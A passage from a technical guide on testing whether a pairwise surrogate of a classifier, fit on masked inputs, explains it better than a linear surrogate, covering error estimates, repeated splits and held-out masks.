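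The standard error covers only the choice of test masks. A different set of fitting masks would also change the coefficients. Repeating the test with several random splits helps check whether the result is stable and requires no further queries, but the splits share data, so the repeated results are not independent confirmations. A comparison that also includes triples or several lists of selected pairs needs a final set of masks reserved for testing the winner, because the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is.

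If the pairwise surrogate does not score higher than the linear one, the classifier may have few pair effects, or there may have been too few queries to estimate them. Refitting both surrogates on half of the fitting masks helps distinguish these cases. If the pairwise score rises steeply from the half set to the full set while the linear score stays flat, more queries may put the pairwise surrogate ahead. If both scores stay flat, more queries are unlikely to help. For an input with too many pairs to list, ProxySPEX can replace the pairwise surrogate in the same test.
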